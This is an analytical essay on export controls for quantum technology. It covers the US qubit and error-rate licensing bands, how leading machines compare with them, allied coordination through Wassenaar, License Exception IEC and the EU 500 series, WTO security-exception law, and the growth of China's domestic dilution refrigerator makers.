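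The other measurement is C-NOT error, the average chance that a C-NOT gate between neighbouring physical qubits goes wrong. A C-NOT gate flips one qubit only if a second qubit is 1. Together with operations on single qubits, C-NOT gates are enough for any quantum calculation.

| Working physical qubits | Highest C-NOT error that needs a licence | Chance that one round of gates has no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
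| 34–99 | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% | 59% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% | 37% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% | 17% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 2,000 or more | Any | Depends on the error rate |

The first two columns come from the rule. The third is calculated for the smallest machine and the highest error in each band. In one round, every qubit takes part in one two-qubit gate, so a 100-qubit machine performs 50 gates. At an error of 0.1 percent, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent.

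The controls cover larger machines even when their error rates are higher. A machine with 1,100 qubits and an error of 0.6 percent would usually go wrong in the first round, so it could do very little without error correction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes it because a large machine can use some of its qubits to correct errors. According to BIS, the tolerable error rises with the number of qubits and levels off at about 1 percent at around 2,000 qubits. One percent is close to the threshold for the surface code, the best-studied method of error correction.

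That reasoning doesn't explain why the top band has no error limit. A machine with 2,000 qubits and an error of 5 percent would need a licence, although adding qubits would make its error correction worse. BIS may consider building such a machine enough of an achievement to justify requiring a licence, since it treats the qubit count as a measure of progress in design and manufacturing.

The lower end is harder to explain. BIS says that 34 qubits at the specified error represent "a high level of technological sophistication" but gives no calculation. Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of IonQ, guessed that the thresholds might mark the point at which ordinary computers can no longer simulate a quantum one, according to *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*, a 2024 New Scientist report. The 34-qubit threshold fits this guess poorly. If describing 30 qubits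 takes 16 gigabytes of memory, describing 34 takes 16 times as much, or 256 gigabytes, which a single large server can hold.

The entry also leaves out quantum annealers, which solve optimisation problems by settling slowly into a low-energy state. D-Wave sells annealers with more than 4,000 qubits, which would put them far into the top band if only the qubit count mattered. But annealers of this kind can't run the codebreaking algorithms that worry governments.

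### Three machines

Helios, Willow and IBM's Heron are good tests of the bands because their makers have published qubit counts and error rates.

1. Quantinuum launched Helios in November 2025 with 98 qubits and an average two-qubit error of 0.079 percent. The limit for a machine of that size is 0.01 percent. Helios makes about eight times too many errors to need a licence.
2. Google's specification for Willow gives 105 qubits and an average two-qubit error of 0.33 percent. The limit is 0.1 percent, so Willow doesn't need a licence either. Google measured 0.14 percent on a second Willow chip with a different type of gate, which is still above the limit.
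3. Heron has 156 qubits, so its limit is also 0.1 percent. In November 2025 IBM said that 57 of the 176 links between qubits on its latest version had an error below 0.1 percent. The other 119 links were therefore at or above the limit. IBM's figures don't give the average directly, but it is very likely too high for Heron to need a licence.

| Machine | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit for that size | Licence under the computer entry? |
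| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helios | 98 | 0.079% | 0.01% | No |
| Willow | 105 | 0.33% | 0.1% | No |
| Heron, latest version of 2025 | 156 | 0.1% or more on most links | 0.1% | Very probably not |

So three of the leading machines of 2025 fall outside BIS's entry for quantum computers. Their qubit chips do too, because the rule covers such parts only if they are specially designed for a controlled computer. A seller could still need a licence for some buyers, such as the Chinese quantum institutions that BIS added to its Entity List in May 2024. The refrigerators and amplifiers for a superconducting machine may also exceed their own thresholds when sold separately.

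The controls also rank the machines oddly. In the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues, Helios completed calculations about seven times as large as Willow could, yet its error rate is much further from the limit for its number of qubits. With two more qubits and the same error rate, Helios would need a licence, because the limit jumps tenfold between 99 and 100 qubits, far more than at any later step. There is no sign that Quantinuum chose 98 qubits to avoid the licence requirement, but a company that wanted to export a very accurate machine freely would have good reason to stay below 100. Nvidia similarly designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits on AI chips.

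### Qubits compared with TPP

A chip's total processing performance follows from its design, so every H200 has the same figure, and Nvidia can work it out before making the first chip. By contrast, companies build quantum computers in small numbers and tune each one individually. Error rates drift with the calibration and often improve after delivery, so a machine that fell outside the controls when it left the factory could fall within them a year later without any new hardware. The rule also doesn't specify how to average the error rates. Makers may report a median or a mean, and may test gates one at a time or all together. Testing them together usually gives higher error rates.

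Engineers can also add up the computing power of chips, because many AI jobs can be split among them. BIS relied on this in its November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a data centre may provide up to 12 million TPP without a licence to a company based in China or another restricted country. That equals about 760 H200s. The count can include several sites if they share resources or workloads, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) also notes.

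Qubits don't add up the same way, because two separate 50-qubit machines can't do a 100-qubit calculation. But if engineers learn to link machines well, a buyer could assemble a computer above the control threshold from modules below it. BIS seems to have anticipated this, because the parts it can control include "coherent interconnects", the links that carry quantum states between chips.

The two measurements also mean different things for different types of quantum computer. On Willow, a qubit can interact directly only with its neighbours. To make distant qubits interact, the machine has to swap their states along the chip, and each swap takes three C-NOT gates. Connecting opposite corners of a ten-by-ten grid takes 17 swaps and a final gate, or 52 gates in all. If each gate has a 0.33 percent error rate, the chance of at least one error is about 16 percent. Helios moves its ions, so any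 two can interact directly with an error of about 0.08 percent. The C-NOT figure covers only gates between neighbours, so it doesn't reflect this advantage.

It also doesn't account for speed, the only thing TPP measures. At the benchmark speeds given earlier, a calculation that took Willow a day would take Helios about 180 years, assuming both could finish it. Photonic machines are even harder to classify. BIS acknowledges that they create qubits during the calculation and then discard them, so an inspector may find none to count.

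The most serious problem is error correction, because the machines that governments fear will depend on it. A machine with 1,100 qubits and an error of 0.6 percent needs a licence. A surface code with a distance of 23 would use 1,057 of its qubits to make one logical qubit. By the formula given earlier, with a threshold of 1 percent, the logical qubit's error rate would be roughly 0.6¹², or about 2 in 1,000. Helios, which doesn't need a licence, has already stored a logical qubit with an error of about 5 in a million, using 73 physical qubits. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor, but the difference is several hundredfold.

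BIS could instead count logical qubits, or limit how many operations a machine can complete before it fails. The DOE competition already uses a target of this kind. Such a measure would better reflect what a codebreaker needs, but it would depend on the software and the error-correcting code as well as the hardware. A customer who found a better error-correcting code could raise a machine's rating after buying it. Physical qubit counts and gate error rates are poor measures of what a machine can do, but officials can apply them to the machine a company wants to ship.

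### Research towards a machine that doesn't exist

Anh Nguyen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, makes the most thorough case against these thresholds. Several governments adopted almost identical bands of up to 2,000 qubits, but the largest processor Nguyen could find was IBM's Condor, with 1,121 qubits in 2023, and no quantum computer was yet useful. Nguyen concludes that the controls really regulate the laboratories, equipment and people involved in developing a useful quantum computer, and above all the exchange of knowledge between them.

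Nguyen uses the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary" to explain why governments would do this so early. The term means a shared picture of the future a technology will bring, which guides what people do now. Governments have imagined that quantum computers would transform every industry or break the world's encryption, and that the first demonstration of one would be another Sputnik. On this view, the controls partly serve to advertise a state's ambitions. Quantum scientists called BIS's thresholds baffling, and Nguyen finds that BIS cited no scientific studies for them and named no experts it had consulted.

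The complaint about evidence is fair, and the oddities at 34, 100 and 2,000 qubits support it. Nguyen's claim that the limits are hypothetical is true only of some bands. Condor had enough qubits for the seventh band and would have needed a licence if its error had been 0.6 percent or less. Helios was two qubits short of needing one. Even the top band is closer than it looks, at least in qubit count. In 2025 a team at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms as qubits in a single array, but it didn't perform gates between them, so they wouldn't count as connected.

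Nguyen cites as further evidence that imagination drives policy the fact that the new controls omit sensors, which are closer to military use, but accepts that older entries may already cover them. Governments also don't need much imagination to worry about codebreaking, since mathematicians have known since 1994 how a large enough quantum computer would break codes. The US rule lets most foreign scientists in American laboratories keep working with the controlled know-how, subject to reporting.

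A defender of early controls can reply that a government that waits until a useful machine exists will act too late. By then the target may own refrigerators that last for years, know how to use them and have its own suppliers. Chinese companies announced their own dilution refrigerators within about two years, so a government can lose much of its leverage by waiting even briefly. BIS wrote in 2024 that it was setting limits for a "near-term generation" of machines.

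The history of AI chips only partly supports this reply. The chips were already a mature product when BIS controlled them in October 2022, and the controls still cut China's supply, so a late control can work if the choke point lasts. By waiting, BIS also learned which products mattered and could set its limits around chips that developers were already using, whereas it had to guess where to set them for quantum computers.

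Early controls also have drawbacks. The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* summarises several scholars who fear that restricting an immature technology will slow research and divide it between rival blocs. Two of them, Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su, argue that the young industry also lacks the established supply chains and choke points that make export controls effective. Their argument holds for most of the parts that atomic machines use, but it is too broad for refrigerators.

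The case for acting early is stronger for refrigerators than for computers. A refrigerator's cooling power is a stable property of a product that laboratories already buy, and refusing a licence could slow their work immediately. The computer bands don't yet restrict the leading machines examined above, so for now they cost sellers little and deny China little. That could change quickly, because a successor to Helios with twice as many qubits and the same error rate would need a licence for export to any country not covered by a licence exception.

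The quantum thresholds are based on a guess, so they need frequent revision, but they have rarely been revised. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) covers the notable changes to US rules from January 2025 to June 2026 and mentions none to the quantum entries. Over the same period, BIS changed its policy on AI chips several times, although it understood those chips far better.

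## How supplier countries align their rules

American export thresholds mostly apply to American sellers, but the largest maker of refrigerators for quantum computers is Finnish, and the best-established laser makers are German and Japanese. A Chinese laboratory that is refused a sale in one country can try a supplier in another.

This has reportedly happened with dilution refrigerators. British officials refused an export licence for Oxford Instruments equipment, and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences then obtained refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors before Finland had fully implemented its own controls. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) describes the case, summarising an analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The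 two governments may have agreed on the policy and differed only in timing, but the Finnish controls came too late to stop that sale, and a laboratory can use a refrigerator for years.

A country that refuses alone also loses business. In the case above, the British company lost the sale and the Beijing academy got its refrigerators anyway. Each further refusal gives the remaining suppliers more to gain by selling, because the last willing supplier gets the whole market. A government therefore has good reason to wait until it is confident that the others will refuse too.

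If each government has a 90 percent chance of refusing a particular sale, a control works 90 percent of the time when only one country makes the product. When three countries make it, all three must refuse, so the control works 73 percent of the time (0.9³). For dilution refrigerators, which five Western countries make, the figure is 59 percent. These calculations assume that each government decides independently. Perfect coordination would raise both figures to 90 percent.

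### The Wassenaar deadlock

Governments have usually coordinated these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members each write its common list into their own law. The arrangement is voluntary, and members decide for themselves whether to license a particular sale. China is not a member. Every addition to the list requires consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block it.

Members discussed controls on quantum computers but did not reach consensus, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A European Commission white paper from January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

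The summary of the IISS analysis slightly overstates this by calling it a collapse of consensus. Wassenaar members still made some decisions in 2025, and the European Union added them to its own list the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. SIPRI also points out that governments used the arrangement to discuss controls on quantum computers, chips and 3D printing that they later adopted separately. Additions to the Wassenaar list were often slow even without a Russian veto.

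Russia can block new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus, so some states adopt matching national controls outside it. These plurilateral controls cover fewer countries. India, for example, is a Wassenaar member, and its defence research agency is funding the development of a dilution refrigerator. If Wassenaar members had agreed to list such refrigerators, India would have been expected to control their export. Under the plurilateral approach, India can choose whether to adopt the same controls.

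### License Exception IEC

The US rule of September 2024 gives other governments a reason to copy its controls by offering an exemption called License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC).

1. BIS requires a licence to send the newly listed quantum items almost anywhere in the world. The requirement covers even Canada, Australia and Britain, which have traditionally enjoyed broad exemptions, as the National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here* (2026) notes.
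2. Another government adopts controls on the same items, with equivalent technical limits.
3. BIS compares the two sets of controls. If it considers them equivalent, it lists the country as an eligible destination for those items.
4. Companies can then ship the items to that country without applying for a licence. The exception also covers re-exports among eligible countries.

When BIS announced the rule, Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, said the exception was for "trusted partners". BIS also delayed compliance by 60 days for quantum items going to certain destinations, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commerce Department Implements New Export Controls on Quantum Computing* (2024). Cho and Shagina name Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom among the countries that qualify.

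The exception is most valuable to companies that send parts back and forth across borders. Cryomech needs a US licence to send one of its strongest pulse tubes from the United States to Bluefors, its Finnish parent, unless Finland qualifies for the exception. Bluefors, Finland's largest quantum supplier, therefore has a commercial interest in Finnish controls that match the American ones, even though it may lose customers in China because of them.

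It is less clear how much pressure IEC puts on governments. Alavi and Guryanova (2025) argue in *Regulatory measures on goods and services in the quantum computing industry* that the United States has used its licensing scheme to divide the world into four groups. Countries with matching controls are exempt, other Wassenaar members must apply for licences, most remaining countries have a harder time getting them, and China, Russia and a few others are shut out. They call the outcome for the second group highly unpredictable, which seems overstated because BIS presumes approval for nearly all Wassenaar members. IEC mainly gives an ally less paperwork and delay, which matters to a company making frequent shipments but is a modest reward for a government that has to write a new law.

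### Europe's 500 series

The European Union could not simply copy the American list. The European Commission updates the common list of controlled goods in the EU's dual-use regulation, but its updates must reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the international regimes or in treaties. Wassenaar members had not agreed on controls for quantum computers, so the Commission had no Wassenaar decision on which to base an update.

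EU member states could still set their own rules, and at least six, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted national controls close to the American ones. Separate national lists work poorly in a single market because a dealer in a country without controls could buy equipment from a country that has them and then export it.

In its 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed updating the EU list on the basis of commitments by member states to control items that Wassenaar had not agreed to control. Member states would first confirm among themselves that they had accepted these commitments. They confirmed the first set on 23 May 2025, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. The Commission put the resulting entries in a new "500 series", which exists only in the EU list. The entries cover quantum technologies, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing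 and other goods. They took effect on 15 November 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

This arrangement is slightly circular, because the regulation limits the Commission to acting on international commitments, and the member states made these commitments so that it could act. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union can still block an update by objecting within two months, and either can extend that period by another two months.

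The EU also moved faster than observers expected. In March 2025 Alavi and Guryanova thought a unified European framework would take a long time and require a significant overhaul of EU law. The member states made their commitments two months later, and the controls were in force within six months after that. The member states used the same procedure in April 2026 for the chip controls that took effect that November. The EU now has a way to add items that Russia blocks, though the quantum entries came 14 months after the American rule.

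Britain, which has left the EU, introduced controls in 2024 and later aligned them with the EU's. Switzerland, also outside the EU, announced controls in 2025, according to The Quantum Insider's *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies* (2025). Japan adopted comparable restrictions, mainly on quantum computers, circuits that operate at extremely low temperatures, and related technologies.

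South Korea also has controls on quantum computing, and SIPRI has a project on coordinating them with American and European controls. South Korea and Japan have clashed over export controls before. In 2019 South Korea took Japan to the World Trade Organization (WTO) over Japanese restrictions on chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. A study cited in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) found that the restrictions drastically cut trade in those chemicals between the two countries. A government that depends on an ally's parts has to consider that the ally might withhold them.

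### Matching lists and separate decisions

Kolja Brockmann, in a November 2026 paper for SIPRI, counted at least 38 countries with controls on quantum technology. The EU's 27 members presumably account for most of them, because one list now applies to them all. The controls have spread widely, but matching lists in 38 countries are a weaker control than the number suggests.

Officials in each country still decide which licences to grant, even inside the EU. Two countries can have the same refrigerator threshold and treat the same Chinese buyer differently, for instance if one presumes denial and the other weighs each case. Cho and Shagina think harmonised European rules have made another case like the Beijing academy's less likely. They are probably right about gaps in timing, but the new rules don't oblige Finland to refuse a sale because Britain has.

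Countries that copy the American list omit the same items, such as lasers and the regenerator compounds inside pulse tubes. According to the IISS analysis, helium-3 and quantum-grade diamond fall mostly under older rules with uneven coverage. Countries' rules are most closely aligned on quantum computers, which hardly anyone outside the leading companies can yet build, and much less aligned on some of the materials.

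The United States also promotes coordination through the Quantum Development Group, a coalition of 13 countries that works on supply chains, research collaboration and investment security. An American executive order of June 2026 calls for keeping quantum-enabling technologies from adversaries and for coordinating export controls with allies. The group should find it easier to agree than the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, because it is smaller and doesn't include Russia. Its members could usefully tell one another which export licences they have refused, but each still needs its own export law to stop a shipment.

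### The bargain over chipmaking tools

The United States found it easier to coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment than on quantum parts because it needed the agreement of only two foreign governments, the Dutch and the Japanese. Each type of quantum part requires the agreement of a different group of governments.

The foreign direct product rule also gives the United States more leverage over the chip industry than over a German laser maker that may use no American technology or parts. The United States has to persuade the German government to control such a company's exports, and License Exception IEC, which waives some US license requirements for countries with equivalent controls, is a fairly mild incentive.

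However, each government gives up much less trade by restricting quantum technology than by restricting chip equipment. The five leading chip toolmakers' sales to China in one year were more than a hundred times Bluefors's annual revenue from all its customers. Losing every Chinese refrigerator order would affect Bluefors but have little effect on Finland's economy. This may explain why dozens of countries adopted quantum controls within about three years, while three governments are still arguing over the details of chip equipment controls.

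Governments that agree to restrict the same kind of product can still leave a good deal of trade open if they word their rules differently or forbid sales to different buyers.

### The WTO objection

Export controls may conflict with international trade law. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty of the WTO, generally forbids quantitative restrictions on exports. Article I requires a member to give all other members any trading advantage it gives to one. The US chip controls restrict exports and treat China differently from other countries, and in December 2022 China requested formal consultations over them at the WTO. China has since expanded the complaint three times, but no WTO panel has heard the case.

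Quantum controls raise the same questions. IEC seems especially open to challenge under Article I, because it allows licence-free trade only with countries that adopt a particular foreign policy.

The United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations. The first concerns nuclear materials. The second concerns trade in arms, or trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment. The third is war or another emergency in international relations.

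The words "which it considers" appear to let each country judge for itself, and for decades governments mostly treated the exception that way. In a 2019 dispute over Russian limits on transit from Ukraine, a WTO panel ruled that panels could review parts of a country's claim to the exception, though Russia won on the facts. In December 2022 the United States lost two cases, over steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong, because the panels found no emergency. One panel described the standard as "a state of affairs, of the utmost gravity".

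Jaffe concludes that China's case against the chip controls is a close call. He thinks the United States would do better to argue that the controls keep supplies from the Chinese military than to claim an emergency. He draws on a test proposed by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether there is military tension between the countries. Reuters provided evidence on the first point in 2024, when it reported that Chinese military bodies had acquired Nvidia processors despite the ban.

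The same argument is weaker for quantum computers. Nobody can show that an army is using one for codebreaking, because no machine has yet reached the thresholds for it. A refrigerator sent to a university laboratory may one day contribute to military work, but counting that shipment as trade that supplies a military establishment is a loose reading of the exception. Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su, whose article The Regulatory Review summarises, worry that the exception is broad enough to let governments restrict a technology for what it might later do. János Székely, in another study covered there, goes further and finds no clear basis in international law for security controls on AI and quantum technology outside armed conflict.

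A defender can reply that governments wrote the exception to leave themselves room for judgement. According to Jaffe, WTO panels have never rejected a country's claim that an essential security interest was at stake, or found that export controls break the treaty's main obligations. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export restrictions, and the other members rejected the complaint with little explanation. A security exception would also be of little use if it applied only once an enemy had a working codebreaking machine.

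A WTO ruling is unlikely in any case. As Alavi and Guryanova point out, China has its own export controls, so a victory against the American ones could be used against China. The losing side could also appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, where the case would stall because the body has not functioned for years. The United States has blocked the appointment of its members. The legal objection is therefore more likely to influence governments that care about trade rules than to stop the controls. Those governments also have to defend their own measures, since every country that copies the American list imposes its own export restrictions. For this reason, *Not Trading With the Enemy*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, examines the legality of the Dutch and Japanese chip controls as well as the American ones.

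### European doubts about following Washington

European governments have the more practical worry that they will bear the burden of a policy Washington controls. *Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (2024), a report from Clingendael, the Netherlands Institute of International Relations, described EU members as caught between China's technological rise, stalled international regimes and unilateral American action. The report predicted that controls on quantum technology, AI and biotechnology would follow those on chip equipment.

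A European country that adopts the whole list gives up current sales, while the United States gives up mostly possible future ones. According to the IISS analysis, Europe has fewer leading quantum computer companies than the United States but a disproportionate share of the parts suppliers. The refrigerator threshold covers some products that Bluefors can sell today, whereas the American computer thresholds don't yet restrict the leading American machines examined earlier.

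The United States can also change its policy after its allies have committed themselves, as it did on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. If it began to approve quantum sales to China in the same way, European companies would have lost customers to protect a restriction that no longer existed. IEC makes allies more dependent on American decisions because BIS judges whether their controls are equivalent. A country could lose its exemption if BIS tightened the list and that country's parliament didn't follow.

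The Clingendael report recommended that the European countries with important quantum suppliers form a coalition and agree on standards before seeking EU-wide rules. It also recommended that Europe work with Japan and South Korea on arrangements less centred on the United States. *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology* (Gorman and Pugh, 2026) argues instead for closer alignment among the United States, Japan and Europe on both innovation and economic security. The two proposals overlap a good deal, because a European coalition would still have to negotiate with Washington, and would have more leverage if it could represent both Bluefors and TOPTICA.

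The 500 series gives the EU some independence. Its AI chip thresholds already differ from the American ones, so the member states can evidently set their own limits. They have hardly done so for quantum computers, since the national lists that Nguyen compared use almost the same qubit bands as the American list.

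## How China has responded

Finland, where Bluefors is based, began requiring export licences for large dilution refrigerators on 19 August 2024. Two months earlier, the Chinese company Origin Quantum had announced a refrigerator whose cooling power exceeded the licensing threshold. Critics of quantum controls think the two events are connected. They argue that a government that denies a rival foreign goods creates a market for domestic ones, and so helps the rival develop its own suppliers, which the government wanted to prevent.

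### Controls and refrigerators since 2018

The United States first acted against China's quantum programme by putting organisations on the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses licences for sales to listed organisations. In November 2021 and March 2022 the Commerce Department added three Chinese quantum organisations and one Russian one for seeking American technology for military purposes, according to *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the Quantum Question* (Howell, 2023). The Chinese organisations included QuantumCTek, one of the country's earliest quantum start-ups, and a research institute at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei.

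In May 2024 the department added 22 more (Taylor, 2024, *US Restricts Exports to Top Quantum Labs in China*). By then the stated reason was broader. *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here* (Huber, 2024) points out that the rule cited China's quantum capabilities in general and alleged no direct military ties. Many of the institutions publish their work in international journals.

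Individual countries introduced controls on goods at different times. The Chinese company Hexin Instruments (禾信仪器), which plans to buy a majority of the refrigerator maker Liangyi, listed these controls in a 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, *关于发行股份及支付现金购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函的回复*. Spain's list of June 2023 covered quantum computers but not refrigerators. PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Supply Chain* dates France's controls on refrigerators to February 2024, and Britain followed in April.

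| Date | Controls | Chinese refrigerators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | BIS starts a review of emerging technologies, including quantum | Chinese Academy of Sciences restarts its research |
| June 2021 | | The Academy's prototype runs at 10.9 mK |
| November 2021 | US puts QuantumCTek on the Entity List | |
| March–June 2023 | Spain controls quantum computers | A university team in Anhui reaches 8.5 mK; QuantumCTek starts deliveries |
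| October 2023 | | Origin Quantum announces its first model |
| February–April 2024 | France and Britain control refrigerators | QuantumCTek announces "mass production" |
| May–June 2024 | US lists 22 more quantum organisations | Zhileng delivers a 7.45 mK model; Origin announces a larger one |
| July–September 2024 | Italy, Germany, Finland and the US control refrigerators | |
| Early 2025 | US lists Physike, a refrigerator maker | Industry ministry asks for a refrigerator to match Western ones |

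### What the Chinese refrigerators can do

Judging by their published specifications, the newest Chinese refrigerators are about as good as Western ones. Asia Times reported in 2023 that two physicists at Anhui University had built the 8.5 mK machine and then founded Zhileng to sell refrigerators. China Daily's *GUi-backed company sets new record with dilution refrigerator* (2024) describes the model that Zhileng delivered a year later. China Services Info's *Key component of quantum computer developed in East China* gives figures for Origin's first model. CGTN's *China makes breakthrough in quantum computing dilution refrigerator* (2024) reported on its successor, the SL1000. The table adds PostQuantum's figures for the other machines.

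| Refrigerator | Lowest temperature | Cooling power at about 0.1 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Instruments Proteox5mK, 2020 | below 5 mK | over 850 µW |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl | – | over 1,000 µW |
| Anhui University prototype, 2023 | 8.5 mK | 435 µW |
| QuantumCTek EZ-Q, 2023 | about 10 mK | 450 µW |
| Origin Quantum, first model, 2023 | below 12 mK | at least 400 µW |
| Zhileng ZL-DR400, 2024 | 7.45 mK | – |
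| Origin Quantum SL1000, 2024 | – | 1,000 µW |
| CASQI (Academy of Sciences spin-out), 2025 | 6.6 mK | 2,000 µW |

The Chinese models of 2023 fall below the American threshold of 600 microwatts. QuantumCTek probably didn't choose 450 microwatts to stay under that limit, a possibility raised by PostQuantum, because deliveries began more than a year before BIS published the limit, and the American rule doesn't govern what a Chinese company sells in China. For Chinese laboratories that weren't on the Entity List, the first Chinese models replaced Western refrigerators of the same strength that they could still buy without an American licence.

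The announced figures leave out much of what a laboratory needs to know. Many of the temperatures were measured in empty refrigerators, whereas a working one contains hundreds of cables that carry heat down to the qubits. PostQuantum found no published data from any Chinese maker on vibration, which disturbs qubits. The Chinese machines had run for two or three years at most, compared with a decade or more for some Western ones. CASQI got its 2,000 microwatts by running four dilution units side by side, so the figure is hard to compare with an ordinary refrigerator's.

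Few prices are available for the Chinese models. China Services Info put the price of a foreign refrigerator at 4 million to 6 million yuan in 2023, or about $550,000 to $820,000.

### From announcements to sales

Global Times' *China makes breakthrough on dilution refrigerator for quantum computing chips* (2024) reported that QuantumCTek's refrigerator was already in mass production. That term doesn't indicate how many were made, and a busy company in this market might sell only a few dozen machines a year. PostQuantum counts at least ten Chinese makers and says that one of them, Zhileng, claims it can produce 60 refrigerators a year, but neither figure shows how many refrigerators these companies have sold.

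The Hexin filing is better evidence, because it gives Liangyi's revenue and was written in reply to a stock exchange's questions. Liangyi's sales of cryogenic systems, mainly dilution refrigerators, were 12.1 million yuan in 2023, 15.6 million in 2024 and 80.2 million in 2025. At foreign competitors' prices, that would be two or three refrigerators in 2023, three or four in 2024, and between 13 and 20 in 2025. The numbers would be higher if Liangyi charges less.

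This is real series production on a small scale. Liangyi's total revenue in 2025, including cables, filters and other components, was 154.6 million yuan (about €19 million), less than a tenth of Bluefors's. PostQuantum called Liangyi the Chinese refrigerator start-up with the highest revenue in 2024, so its Chinese competitors probably sell fewer machines. If Zhileng really sold 60 refrigerators a year at foreign prices, its revenue from them would be three to four and a half times Liangyi's.

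Constanza Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk in 2026 that Chinese makers had built perhaps one or two systems each, possibly more, but certainly not hundreds, and that she thought they weren't selling beyond the top academic laboratories. The filing suggests that she was right that they hadn't built hundreds, but that she underestimated sales outside those laboratories. Technology companies accounted for 61 percent of Liangyi's revenue in 2025, although that share includes components as well as refrigerators.

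Liangyi still imports some parts, including vacuum pumps and pulse tubes. Western governments restricted the strongest pulse tubes in 2024, and Liangyi began buying some pulse tubes from Chinese suppliers the same year. PostQuantum, however, says that China has no pulse tubes good enough for a dilution refrigerator. Hexin's filing is probably more reliable on this point, since Liangyi buys pulse tubes. But Hexin had a reason to be optimistic, because it was assuring the exchange that Liangyi could survive being put on the Entity List.

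### The case that controls backfired

*Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 commentary by Elias Huber for the London think tank RUSI, makes the fullest case that controls have helped Chinese suppliers. Huber, who also wrote the 2024 article on the Entity List, argues that these suppliers mainly lacked customers. A laboratory with a large grant and a deadline would rather buy a proven Finnish refrigerator than be the first user of a Chinese one. In his account, controls forced laboratories to buy locally, which gave them a strong reason to help suppliers get their products working.

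In Hefei in 2024, Huber saw that a local company had started making amplifiers and was offering research groups discounted samples. The groups could not buy foreign amplifiers, so they were happy to test the samples and report faults. Some people in the city told Huber that the restrictions were good for its industry. Chinese suppliers can also repair machines on site, while foreign machines may have to be sent back to Europe or the United States.

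PostQuantum has a similar story about CSSC Pengli, a Nanjing company that made coolers for medical scanners before it turned to quantum refrigerators. Its founder, Chen Jie, called the Entity List an "Honor Roll" and said that orders were pouring in. (PostQuantum dates the interview to June 2023, just after the listing, but the Hexin filing dates the listing to May 2024, so one of them is wrong.)

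The new suppliers may also undermine Western controls on other countries, since refusing to sell to Iran achieves little if a Chinese company will. *China starts exporting quantum computers*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Origin Quantum was preparing to sell refrigerators to South Africa, Russia and Iran. Huber expects fierce competition at home to push more Chinese suppliers to sell abroad.

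Even so, Huber's claim is more modest than the word "backfire" suggests. He accepts that the controls disrupted Chinese research in the short term, and wrote in 2024 that they would probably not preserve American leadership "beyond a decade". Many supporters of controls would consider another decade of American leadership a success.

### What China was already funding

The Chinese refrigerator programmes began before the controls on refrigerators, so the controls can't have started them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built a dilution refrigerator in the late 1970s, dropped the work, and resumed it after the trade war with the United States began in 2018. CSSC Pengli approved its project that year. Zhileng's founders got money from a state-owned investment company in Hefei in 2023. QuantumCTek and Origin had products before any of the 11 countries in Hexin's table controlled refrigerators.

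Fear of controls is a more plausible cause. The Academy's prototype worked in 2021, months before the first quantum additions to the Entity List. At the time, team member Ji Zhongqing told reporters he hoped for a commercial version soon, so that Western sanctions could not hold back China's quantum computers. The American government had been discussing such controls since 2018. Huber himself attributes the supply side to early state support and these warnings, and credits the controls mainly with bringing in customers. PostQuantum exaggerates when it says that BIS did more to build the industry than any Chinese plan or investment fund.

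Liangyi's sales fit Huber's account of demand. Its revenue from systems grew modestly in 2024, then rose fivefold in the first full year after the American and Finnish controls. Hexin lists demand for domestic substitutes first among the reasons for this growth. But it also lists state support, industry-wide growth and better technology, and the sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

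State support increased at almost the same time as the controls. In early 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published 17 quantum tasks to complete by 2026. They included a refrigerator comparable to the leading Western systems and control electronics for more than 1,000 qubits, according to CNAS. For such tasks, the ministry publishes a problem with measurable targets, several teams take it on, and those that succeed earn further rewards (Huber 2026, *China's Quantum Flywheel*). Liangyi's founder leads one of the quantum projects. The refrigerator task suggests that the ministry didn't think China had yet matched Western models, despite what the announcements of 2023 and 2024 implied.

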